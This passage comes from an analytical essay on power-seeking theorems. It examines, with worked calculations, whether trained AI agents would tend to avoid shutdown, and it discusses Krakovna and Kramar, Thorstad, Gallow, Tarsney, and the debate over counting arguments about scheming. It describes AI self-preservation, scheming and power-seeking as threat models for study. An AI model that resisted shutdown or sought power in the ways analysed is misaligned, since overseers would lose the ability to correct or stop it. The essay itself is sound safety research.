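Swapping the rewards of shutdown and a room d steps away is sure to keep the agent running only if shutdown's original reward was more than γ^(1−d) times the room's. For a room ten steps away at γ = 0.9, that factor is 2.58. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 at every step, the room gives 4 at every step, and the states on the way give 0. The agent shuts down because 5 is more than the room's discounted reward of 1.55. After the swap it still shuts down, because 4 is more than the room's new discounted reward of 1.94. If shutdown gave its reward only once, the agent would have gone to the room even before the swap, since the room's total discounted return of 15.5 is more than 5.

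A higher γ can make the swap work for any particular goal in which shutdown has the higher reward. But the required γ depends on the goal, and no value below 1 is high enough for all of them. For the room ten steps away:

| Shutdown's reward as a multiple of the room's | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.926 |
| 1.1 | 0.989 |
| 1.01 | 0.9989 |
| 1.001 | 0.99989 |

In the long corridor, only the first stopping place is one step away, so at γ = 0.99 the guaranteed ratio falls from 459:1 to 1:1. No better guarantee is possible, because if every state has reward 1 except one with reward 0, the agent stays on when shutdown has the 0, shuts down when the first stopping place has it, and is indifferent between the two in every other case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that adding recurrent states can make the share of goals that favour shutdown as small as we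 like. If the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step, the swap argument guarantees this only for rooms right next to the new state.

The convention can also change whether more permutations favour shutdown or survival. In the earlier fork with one bad state, ten transit states and a thousand final states, ten permutations favoured shutdown and one favoured survival at γ = 0.999999. If the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, all 1,012 permutations favour survival at any γ above 1/2.

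Between these two conventions, shutdown could pay for a limited time. If it pays for L steps, the swap works for every goal when

γ^(d−1) + γ^L > 1

For the room ten steps away, this gives a threshold for every finite L:

| Steps for which shutdown pays | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.930 |
| 100 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |
| Forever | no value below 1 is enough |

The right value of L depends on what the agent cares about. Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a set of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. A vase can stay unbroken long after the agent has shut down, so an agent that favours this outcome has reason to value every later step. The one-off convention suits an agent that cares only about what happens while it is running.

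### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose every reward lies between 1 and 2, and an agent that shuts down receives one reward and then nothing. Shutting down is worth at most 2 and staying on is worth at least 1/(1 − γ), so staying on is optimal for every such reward function once γ exceeds 1/2. If we subtract 3 from every reward, they all lie between −2 and −1. Shutting down is then worth at least −2, and staying on is worth at most −1/(1 − γ). Shutting down is therefore optimal for all of these reward functions once γ exceeds 1/2, because a farsighted agent expects more losses from staying on.

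If shutdown pays at every step, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every plan, so the agent's choice stays the same. If shutdown pays once, the constant adds only c to shutting down but still adds c/(1 − γ) to staying on. The difference is

c × γ/(1 − γ)

which is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99. Like the entropy survival bonus, this term is the same for every reward function in an orbit.

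Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes value, death is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 that it never leaves.

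They then consider a version of the agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are nonnegative and some action has a positive value, this agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. The discount factor does not affect either result, because death has a value of exactly 0 and the choice depends only on the sign of the alternative's value. Adding the same constant to all the other rewards can change the agent's choice, because the value of death stays at 0. If death were an explicit state whose reward shifted with the others, the choice would not change.

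The reversal requires nearly all rewards to be negative, because the agent needs only one final state with a positive reward to prefer avoiding shutdown. In the fork, suppose each reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, and shutdown is rewarded only once. As γ approaches 1, the agent avoids shutdown whenever at least one of the k final states has a positive reward, which has probability 1 − (1/2)^k. For nine final states this is 0.998, compared with 0.9 if shutdown is rewarded forever. Even if each reward is negative with probability 0.9, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.61.

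The effect also appears in agents that learn from experience. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents that learn to imitate an expert, using a reward based on a second network's rating of how expert-like their behaviour is. It reports that agents with positive rewards failed in every environment because they prolonged each episode until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than a neutral reward.

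In simulated balancing tasks, episodes usually end when the agent falls. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that if the agent receives a negative reward at every step, ending the episode as soon as possible can be a good strategy. A common remedy is an "alive bonus", a constant added to the reward of every nonterminal state.

### What training reveals about the constant

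If the agent's actions in training did not affect episode length, adding a constant to every reward would have changed every policy's return by the same amount. The agent's behaviour would remain optimal, so the training-compatible set would also contain shifted versions of each goal in it. With one-off shutdown and any γ above 0, a large enough positive shift makes the agent stay on, and a large enough negative shift makes it shut down. Training of this kind therefore does not determine the sign of the rewards, which Krakovna and Kramar assume to be nonnegative.

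*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar problem when a program learns from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preferences. But if someone uses that function as a reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. The suggested remedy is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with reward 0 and include these extra steps in the training data. This brought the highest values of the learned function closer to 0 at every training set size.

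Training in which the agent could end an episode does limit the constant. Suppose the agent always took a coin that paid 10 and ended the episode, when it could have wandered forever with no reward. Adding c to every reward leaves this behaviour optimal only if c is at most 10(1 − γ)/γ, which is 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99. Choosing to end the episode is therefore stronger evidence that the agent places little value on continuing when the agent is more farsighted.

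Training can also put a lower bound on the constant c. If the agent kept walking for a reward of 1 per step when falling would have ended the episode with a reward of 0, then c is at least −1/γ. For an agent with both experiences, c must lie in a fairly narrow range. This range applies to shutdown only if the agent values shutdown as it values the endings it met in training.

### The untried door

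The proof allows paths from the new state back to a training state, as long as the swaps involve only states that the agent never visited. When all rewards are nonnegative, such a path can only strengthen the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown.

Paths in the other direction cause the problem, as in the earlier example of the hall and the garden. The discount factor matters once the two are some distance apart.

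Suppose the hall has a door that the agent never tried in training. Behind it is a one-way passage that takes d steps to walk through and pays nothing. The passage leads to the garden, where the agent can stay forever with reward x per step. The hall pays 1 per step. Counting from the next step, the two plans are worth:

staying in the hall: 1/(1 − γ)

going through the door: γ^d × x/(1 − γ)

Staying is optimal only if x is at most γ^(−d). For a ten-step passage, this limits the garden's reward to 1,024 at γ = 0.5, 2.87 at γ = 0.9 and 1.11 at γ = 0.99. So if a farsighted agent knows about the door and never uses it, the garden's reward can't be much higher than the hall's.

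Thorstad writes that the training assumption leaves the learned reward function "fully unconstrained on unvisited states". Krakovna and Kramar describe it the same way, but the garden is an exception.

Raising γ therefore has two opposing effects. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 increases the number of stopping places in the corridor that qualify for a swap from 22 to 459, but it also lowers the limit on the garden's reward from 2.87 to 1.11, which can rule out swaps that put a high reward there.

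Suppose that in its new state the agent can shut down for a one-off reward of 2.5 or enter the garden, which gives a reward of 0.02 per step. It shuts down at both discount factors, because staying in the garden is worth 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal that favours survival. This goal fits the training at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99, where an agent with that goal would have used the door.

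The same thing happens in the whole orbit. The environment has fourteen states: the hall, ten passage states, the garden, the new state and shutdown. If their rewards are 2.5, 1, 0.02 and eleven 0s, there are 2,184 ways to assign them:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that fit the training | 314 | 322 |
| Favour survival | 46 | 35 |
| Favour shutdown | 48 | 57 |
| Tie | 220 | 230 |

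The garden qualifies for a swap at both discount factors, so the theorem as stated would imply that at least as many goals favour survival as shutdown. In both columns, fewer goals favour survival than shutdown, and the gap is larger for the more farsighted agent.

The total number of compatible goals rises slightly because γ also affects how much rewards in the passage matter. At γ = 0.99, the 12 goals that give 1 to the hall and 2.5 to the garden are no longer compatible. But 20 other goals, none of which favours survival, become compatible. These give 0.02 to the hall and 1 to a passage state, and they become compatible because the agent now cares less about a reward it can collect only once.

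### What the agent knows about the door

One reply is that the agent may not know that the door leads to the garden. It could then value the garden highly and still stay in the hall. In that case, we could infer nothing about the garden's reward from its behaviour, and the swap would produce another goal that it could have learned.

Agents can stay ignorant in this way for a long time. Martin and colleagues give an example in which AIXI chooses between a safe action and one that leads to certain death. It never takes the second action, so it gets no evidence about whether death is possible. Similarly, an agent that never opens a door doesn't find out where it leads, even if it leads somewhere good.

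This reply requires a different definition of the goal set. Krakovna and Kramar's definition refers to the expected reward of each action and doesn't mention the agent's beliefs. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) state explicitly in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* that their notion of optimality depends on the reward the agent actually collects. By that standard, an agent that values the garden highly makes a mistake by staying in the hall, so its goal is not in the set even if the agent couldn't have known it was making a mistake.

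We could instead include every goal for which the agent's behaviour was best *given its beliefs*. If the agent was sure that the door led nowhere, the swap would work again. But the theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally in its new state, so by then it must know that it can reach the garden from there. Both conditions can hold, since an agent can know one route to a place and not another, but the theorem would then depend on what the agent had learned about its environment as well as on its goal.

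Partial knowledge can be nearly as restrictive as certainty. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the door leads to the garden, and otherwise expects a dead end worth 0. If it can't turn back, staying in the hall is optimal as long as the garden's reward is at most ten times the earlier limit. But suppose one unpaid step through the door reveals where it leads, and the agent can then return to the hall. The limits for a ten-step passage are:

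| What the agent believes | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The door leads to the garden | 2.87 | 1.11 |
| A 10 percent chance, with no way back | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| A 10 percent chance, and it can look first | 5.45 | 1.21 |

One lost step matters very little to a farsighted agent. If the agent could have looked and never did, its goal is almost as limited as if it had known about the garden. The reply is therefore strongest for agents that did not suspect the garden existed or had no safe way to check.

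### Later work on these assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is still cited in its 2023 form. *The Veto Variable*, published in September 2026, describes it as replacing the idealized assumption of optimality with one of training-compatibility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more generally that power-seeking theorems assume a lot about the agent's situation. The theorems therefore give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of goals and situations.

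The paper by Gunter and colleagues, the closest follow-up by one of the original authors, assumes a small shift between training and deployment instead of a large one. It also replaces the single shutdown state with a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. These can include states where the agent has handed control to humans for the rest of the run.

One of their theorems assumes an environment in which every policy within ε of the best return reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best return does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe state but has an exit. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can result in an agent that never shuts down.

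This theorem applies to a known reward function that already leads the agent to shut down, and it doesn't involve counting goals. Gunter and colleagues mention two ways to get such a reward function. Heavy discounting can make an objective favour shutdown. So can the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, although an agent with those rewards shuts itself down at once instead of doing anything useful.

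## From counting goals to the probability of learning them

Gunter and colleagues start from a reward function they already know. When nobody knows which goal an agent has learned, predicting its behaviour from a power-seeking theorem takes two premises:

1. Of the goals that fit the agent's training, n times as many favour survival as favour shutdown.
2. Training picks one of these goals without a strong bias against the ones that favour survival.

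If both are true and n is large, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The theorems support only the first premise, and only under their assumptions about shutdown, reward signs and reachable states. Krakovna and Kramar get the second by assuming a uniform draw. A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, states the inference in general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we are much more likely to get an X. How strong would such a reason have to be?

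### How much bias the count can absorb

The proof that Turner and Tadepalli give for their n-to-1 tendency also works for an uneven draw. Suppose that none of the retargeted goals is more than c times less likely than the shutdown-favouring goal it came from. Each of the n permutations then produces a set of survival goals with at least 1/c of the total probability of the shutdown goals. The n sets don't overlap, so we can add them up:

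P(survival goals) ≥ (n/c) × P(shutdown goals)

If we leave out ties, the odds of survival are therefore at least n to c. The long corridor at γ = 0.99 gives n = 459, so a tenfold bias (c = 10) leaves odds of at least about 46 to 1. A thousandfold bias lowers this bound to 0.46 to 1, a probability of about 31 percent.

Because n grows with γ, a more farsighted agent can have a more biased training process and still be likely to survive. In the corridor, n is greater than c when γ^c > 1 − γ:

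| Bias against survival goals (c) | γ needed for better than even odds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.835 |
| 100 | 0.967 |
| 1,000 | 0.9948 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999989 |

These figures assume the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If it collects that reward at every step, n is 1 for every γ below 1, and any bias lowers the guaranteed probability below 1/2.

More training of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias, because the old and new goals explain the agent's training behaviour equally well. If we model training as Bayesian updating, c is the ratio of the two goals' prior probabilities.

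### Priors that favour short descriptions

One natural prior halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. We can describe a permuted goal by describing the original and specifying which state swaps rewards with shutdown. Specifying one of n states takes about log₂ n bits, which makes the permuted goal n times less likely than the original. So c equals n, and the guarantee falls to even odds however many states there are.

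Giving some states shorter names can't raise the guaranteed odds above even. If the i-th swap makes a goal cᵢ times less likely, the guaranteed odds are the sum of the 1/cᵢ, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓᵢ) for names of ℓᵢ bits. By Kraft's inequality, that sum can't exceed 1, or even odds, as long as no name is the beginning of another. Raising γ adds states to the count, but the same limit applies.

The instruction to make the swap also takes bits, and it may have to describe enough of the environment to identify the states. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the guarantee drops to about 1 in 10³⁰.

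This is only a lower bound, and the true odds can be far higher. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 stopping places and each possible goal rewards a single state, either shutdown or one of these places. A goal such as "reward place 17" can be described directly, without first describing a shutdown goal and then altering it. If every state has a ten-bit name, all these goals are equally likely and the odds of survival are 1,000 to 1. If shutdown has a two-bit name and the other states have eleven-bit names, the odds are still about 2 to 1. Both figures hold at every γ above 0.

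A preference for simplicity therefore removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the agent will shut down. To predict whether it will, we would need to know how goals are encoded in actual training.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad considers how permutations might matter even though an agent acts only on its own values. Perhaps an agent that ranks shutdown first does so only by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted value functions. If so, anyone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

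He doubts that this is true of intelligent agents that can learn values, even imperfectly, in reasonably well-chosen environments. He argues that a superintelligence could learn morality nowhere near perfectly and still conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

In terms of the bound, Thorstad claims that c is very large and that it grows with n, as his example of helping or robbing an old lady shows. Suppose his upbringing left a chance of one in a thousand that he would prefer some crime to helping her. If we divide this chance among more possible crimes, each criminal goal becomes less likely and the total remains one in a thousand, so n/c doesn't increase with n.

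Defenders can reply that the example swaps the wrong outcomes. Most people learn as children that helping is good and robbing is bad, so these outcomes correspond to states the agent visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar's permutations do not change the rewards of those states. A closer parallel would be a choice unlike anything in his upbringing.

This reply helps, but people extend their values to unfamiliar cases, and a trained agent might too. So the disagreement is about how much the values an agent learns in familiar states constrain its values in new ones.

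As evidence that they do, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows the reasons, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. In an earlier paper, Thorstad calls the underlying tension the "wise fool problem". Theorists assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, then model it in a way that leaves it unable to understand why it shouldn't.

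Thorstad also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to seeking power. Even if the agent probably avoids shutdown, it may do so to drink green tea or save the whales. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires the further premise that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. This premise does not follow from any value of n/c.

### Dreamland and the choice of what to count

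Thorstad's Dreamland, the large harmless network that replaces the shutdown state, raises a different problem for the second premise, which is whether each state should count separately at all.

The Dreamland count depends less on the discount factor than the shutdown count, which needed average reward. Entering Dreamland takes one step, just like entering one of the two rooms in the eight-state example. If the agent can also stay put in Dreamland, a large enough Dreamland contains a step-for-step copy of either room. Proposition 6.9 then applies at every discount factor, as Thorstad says.

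Defenders can say that a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike. To see how much this matters, replace shutdown in the fork with N dream states, keep the nine final states, and use average reward. If all the rewards are independent draws, the agent enters Dreamland with probability N/(N + 9), which is 0.9 for N = 81. Now suppose that with probability p the agent gives all the dream states the same reward, so that they count as one:

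probability of entering Dreamland = p/10 + (1 − p) × N/(N + 9)

With p = 0.95 and N = 81, this is 0.14. Even an infinitely large Dreamland would raise it only to 0.145.

But the same reasoning applies to the states outside. If the agent has a 95 percent chance of valuing all nine final states alike, its probability of surviving in the ordinary fork falls from 0.9 to 0.52. Defenders therefore need a reason to count the final states separately but not the dream states. They could point out that designers train agents on tasks in the world, so the learned goals are likely to distinguish between outcomes in the world and ignore which sheep the agent is counting. That reason is plausible, but it depends on how designers use agents, not on the number of states.

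### The overfitting parallel

A similar dispute arose in 2024 over "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith had argued that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize.

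Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get every training problem right. Hardly any of these functions do well on the other problems, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

The network could have learned one of the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on the new data. Their parameters were also close to those of networks produced by ordinary training.

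Shuffling the correct answers to the unseen problems in every possible way gives an orbit of functions. Every function in the orbit fits the training data, but a typical one gets only about 1 unseen problem in 15,000 right. The first premise is therefore true here by an enormous margin, but the prediction is still wrong because training is so strongly biased towards the correct function. Krakovna and Kramar's argument treats the rewards of unvisited states much as this one treats the answers to unseen problems.

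Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In the fork under average reward, treating the ten long-run outcomes as equally likely gives survival a probability of 0.9, while treating "survive" and "shut down" as equally likely gives 0.5. If we split each of the nine survival outcomes into ten slightly different ones, the first figure rises to 0.99.

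Defenders of counting arguments replied that neural networks' failure to overfit shows only that training has a strong bias, not that the bias is against scheming. Someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take the possibility of overfitting seriously, and we may be in a similar position about an AI's goals.

The CoinRun agent supports this reply. It hadn't overfitted in the ordinary sense, but it still learned the wrong goal. Getting the coin and running to the wall were both simple goals, so a bias towards simple functions didn't settle which one the agent would learn. But only a few goals were plausible, and counting the permutations of a reward function wouldn't have helped anyone find them.

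Another reply is that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years looking for methods that prevent overfitting, and could measure their progress on data held back from training. There may be no such test of how an agent behaves in a kind of situation that training never included.

Carlsmith prefers his weaker argument that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that one could have said the same about overfitting. They are right that the weaker argument isn't evidence for scheming, but it can still count against confidence that a model won't scheme, because an unknown bias in training is no reason to expect shutdown either.

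A better count would weight each goal by the share of a network's possible parameter settings that produce it, since training adjusts parameters rather than choosing from a list of goals. Then c would be a ratio of two such shares, which is much harder to calculate than n. This weighting still assumes that the network has a goal, which Belrose and Pope also question.

### Rewards built from a few features

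Designers rarely choose a separate reward for every state. They reward things they can measure, such as points or completed tasks, so the rewards of many states rise and fall together. Turner has examined how this affects the theorems. If a reward is a weighted sum of a few features, only rearranging the weights is certain to produce another weighted sum of those features.

Consider the fork with nine final states under average reward, and suppose that the reward depends only on a state's colour. If the colours all have different weights, the orbit divides as follows:

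| What the reward depends on | Favour survival | Favour shutdown | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state separately | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Three colours for the final states, a fourth for shutdown | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One colour for all final states, another for shutdown | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three colours for the final states, one of them also used for shutdown | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Grouping states can therefore weaken the tendency or remove every goal that favours shutdown. Turner gives an example in which grouping strengthens the guarantee, from half of the permutations to two thirds.

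When features are quantities, the signs of the weights matter more than the count. Suppose each final state holds ten units of one of three resources, while shutdown and the transit state hold nothing. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent survives to get it. If all the weights are negative, it shuts down. Rearranging the weights doesn't change their signs, so every goal in an orbit leads to the same choice. Turner makes a similar point about the strategy game StarCraft II, where an agent with only negative weights would learn to throw its resources away.

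The discount factor matters less here than it did for separate rewards. In this example, the choice is the same at every γ above 0. Even if passing through the transit state uses up one unit of each resource, survival is better under every goal with at least one positive weight once γ is above 3/13 (about 0.23). When each state had its own reward, no γ below 1 was high enough for every goal. Here the same weights apply to the resources the agent uses up and the ones it gains, which limits how bad the transit state can be.

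Adding up discounted state rewards is a restriction of this kind. Suppose an agent that stays on makes one of four visible moves at each of fifty steps, while shutting down leads to a single history. If its goal can assign a separate utility to every history, staying on offers 4^50 histories, and the ratio in favour of staying on is about 10³⁰ to 1. If the agent cares only about which of sixteen states it ends up in, the ratio is 16 to 1. A theorem about discounted rewards therefore excludes most of the goals an agent could have, even before considering which goals training would produce.

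### Random desires without permutations

Another approach starts with a probability distribution over goals and calculates what a rational agent would do. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. He assumes that we expect it to like every possible world equally, that it is equally likely to like any given world more or less than we expect, and that learning how much it likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes the others. These assumptions openly include the second premise.

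In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one whatever the discount factor, as in the fork with a single final state.

Gallow finds three biases when an agent has three or more acts to choose from, or later choices to make. If its desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent in one example with three acts. In many simple cases it also tends to preserve its own desires, and it favours acts that lead to more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

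The bias towards later choices is closest to the power-seeking theorems. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. If there are many prizes, the first is unlikely to be the best, so the agent will probably wait.

Gallow's model has no discount factor, and adding one makes a large difference. Suppose there is no limit on the number of prizes, their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each day's delay multiplies a prize's value by γ. The agent knows all the values in advance. The probability that it takes the first prize is

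the sum over m = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^(m(m+1)/2) × (1 − γ^(m+1))/(m + 1)

This gives:

| γ | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the agent usually takes the first prize even though infinitely many others are available later. Having more choices later makes waiting likely only if γ is high enough.

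Gallow also shows that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. With up to nine rounds, the agent has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with playing. If it is equally likely to adopt any of the ten, it plays the first round with probability 0.9 and dies before the game is over with probability about 0.5.

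This limits what follows from counting plans, though the example depends on the agent having to risk death to reach any further choice. In the fork, only an agent that stays on has further choices, and all the risk is in the other branch. Gallow concludes more generally that we have to look at the particular decisions an agent will face and find out what its desires are likely to be.

### When power can and can't rank the options

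Christian Tarsney takes a more favourable view of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He also assumes random goals, with any assignment of utilities to outcomes as likely as its permutations, but some of his results don't rely on permutations. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the first option is at least as good under every goal and better under some.

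Tarsney applies this to survival. If a surviving agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, then survival offers it every lottery that death would, and usually others. This argument avoids most of the trouble with c, because a biased draw can make the extra lotteries less useful to the agent but can't make survival the worse option.

The argument does depend on the horizon when staying on takes time. An agent that values shutdown most could stay on for one step and then shut down, but it would spend that step in another state. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 and the shutdown reward is received at every step from shutdown onward, the delay lowers its normalized return by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. For a farsighted agent, staying on for one step is therefore never much worse than shutting down immediately, as long as shutdown remains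 available. An optimal agent will still shut down immediately if waiting would lower its return even slightly.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then power may not rank them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. In his example, an agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

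| Agent's goal | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent for which only one outcome is bad chooses the option that makes that outcome less likely, while an agent for which only one outcome is good chooses the option that makes that outcome more likely. Permuting the utilities doesn't change either choice, so all the goals in an orbit lead to the same choice, but the two orbits lead to different choices. To predict the choice, we have to know which kind of goal training is more likely to produce.

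The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a successful agent could get its favourite outcome with probability 0.99. Success then gives it an expected utility of at least 0.99. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and failure has utility 0, the attempt has an expected utility of at least 0.89. Every agent whose expected utility without the attempt is lower than this would try, so the prediction no longer depends on n and c.

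Tarsney's model has no discounting. With discounting, a delay before success would make the attempt less attractive. Suppose the agent's present situation is worth 0.5 per step, and the agent must give this up and get nothing until the attempt succeeds. If success takes ten steps, the attempt is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.944. If it takes a thousand, γ must be above about 0.9994. An agent that can keep getting 0.5 per step during the attempt has a reason to try at any γ above 0.

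Tarsney adds that such agents may be rare. In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, nobody can expect anything close to absolute power, and seeking it is risky and has other downsides. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. But he notes that a precise probability may not matter much for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. By that standard, a guarantee would still be alarming after a biased draw had reduced it from 459 to 1 to even odds, provided its other assumptions were true.

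## Goals, horizons and retargeting in trained policies

The power-seeking theorems are about an agent that has a goal and a horizon, and whose choices would change if someone rearranged the rewards. A planning program fits this description because its programmer wrote the goal and the discount factor into it. A neural network's parameters are set by training, and none of them is labelled as a goal or a discount factor. Whether the theorems apply to the network depends on whether anything in it, or in the training process, fills these roles.

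### What reward does during training

In 2022, soon after finishing his thesis, Turner argued that reward is not what a trained network aims at. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest of these methods, the agent takes action a in state s, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

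change in θ = step size × (return that followed) × ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more probable in state s. The return only sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the return is negative. The return works like a learning rate that varies from one experience to the next, and the network never has to represent it.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing litter and reaching for it. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button if it later worked out what the button does, since training never strengthened a decision to press it. A robot that cares about tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might make the robot care about buttons instead. This last argument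 relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes the robot would protect its current goal.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs typically cover small tables of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Turner argues that a real agent exploring like this would soon destroy itself, so it would never gather the experience that the proofs assume.

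A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the essayist Gwern Branwen holds the opposite view, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of the disagreement depends on the algorithm. PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, considers many possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps. It predicts the resulting states with one learned model and their rewards with another, then favours the sequences with the highest predicted total. Such an agent pursues reward, or at least its own estimate of it. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at the moment of acting. He has also conceded that he overlooked the fact that language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore generate thoughts about earning reward, which reinforcement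 learning could strengthen.

Turner's view of his own theorems also changed. In the thesis, he wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his power-seeking papers as examples. He said the idea of reward-maximizing agents had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving such theorems. Elsewhere he is less harsh, saying that the mistake about reward is very strong in the 2021 paper and weaker in the 2022 paper, and that the theorems still give interesting results about utility functions inside an agent's own planning. He has withdrawn the inference from "most reward functions" to what a trained agent will probably do, but none of the mathematics.

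The 2022 theorem can hold even if reward isn't the trained agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision rule, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy. The theorem requires only that a different reward would have produced different behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem requires more, because it permutes the goals inside the agent and so doesn't apply to an agent without goals.

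### Goals that form anyway

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that networks will come to have goals. It defines a policy as planning towards an internally represented goal if the policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper cites experiments in which parts of this ability appeared without anyone building them in. Guez and colleagues found signs of planning in networks that had no planning module, and these networks could solve problems harder than those they were trained on. Freeman and colleagues found that models trained only to earn reward in a simple car-racing environment had also learned to predict the outcomes of actions.

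These experiments show components of goal-directed planning, but not a complete goal. Ngo and colleagues say that how much existing networks plan this way is an open question. Their argument depends on a forecast that networks will plan much more extensively, because such planning uses limited data efficiently and people need it for long tasks.

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent also rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent competently collected keys it could no longer use. This supports Turner's claim that a policy need not aim at its reward. It also supports Ngo and colleagues, because the agent kept pursuing a learned goal in a new situation.

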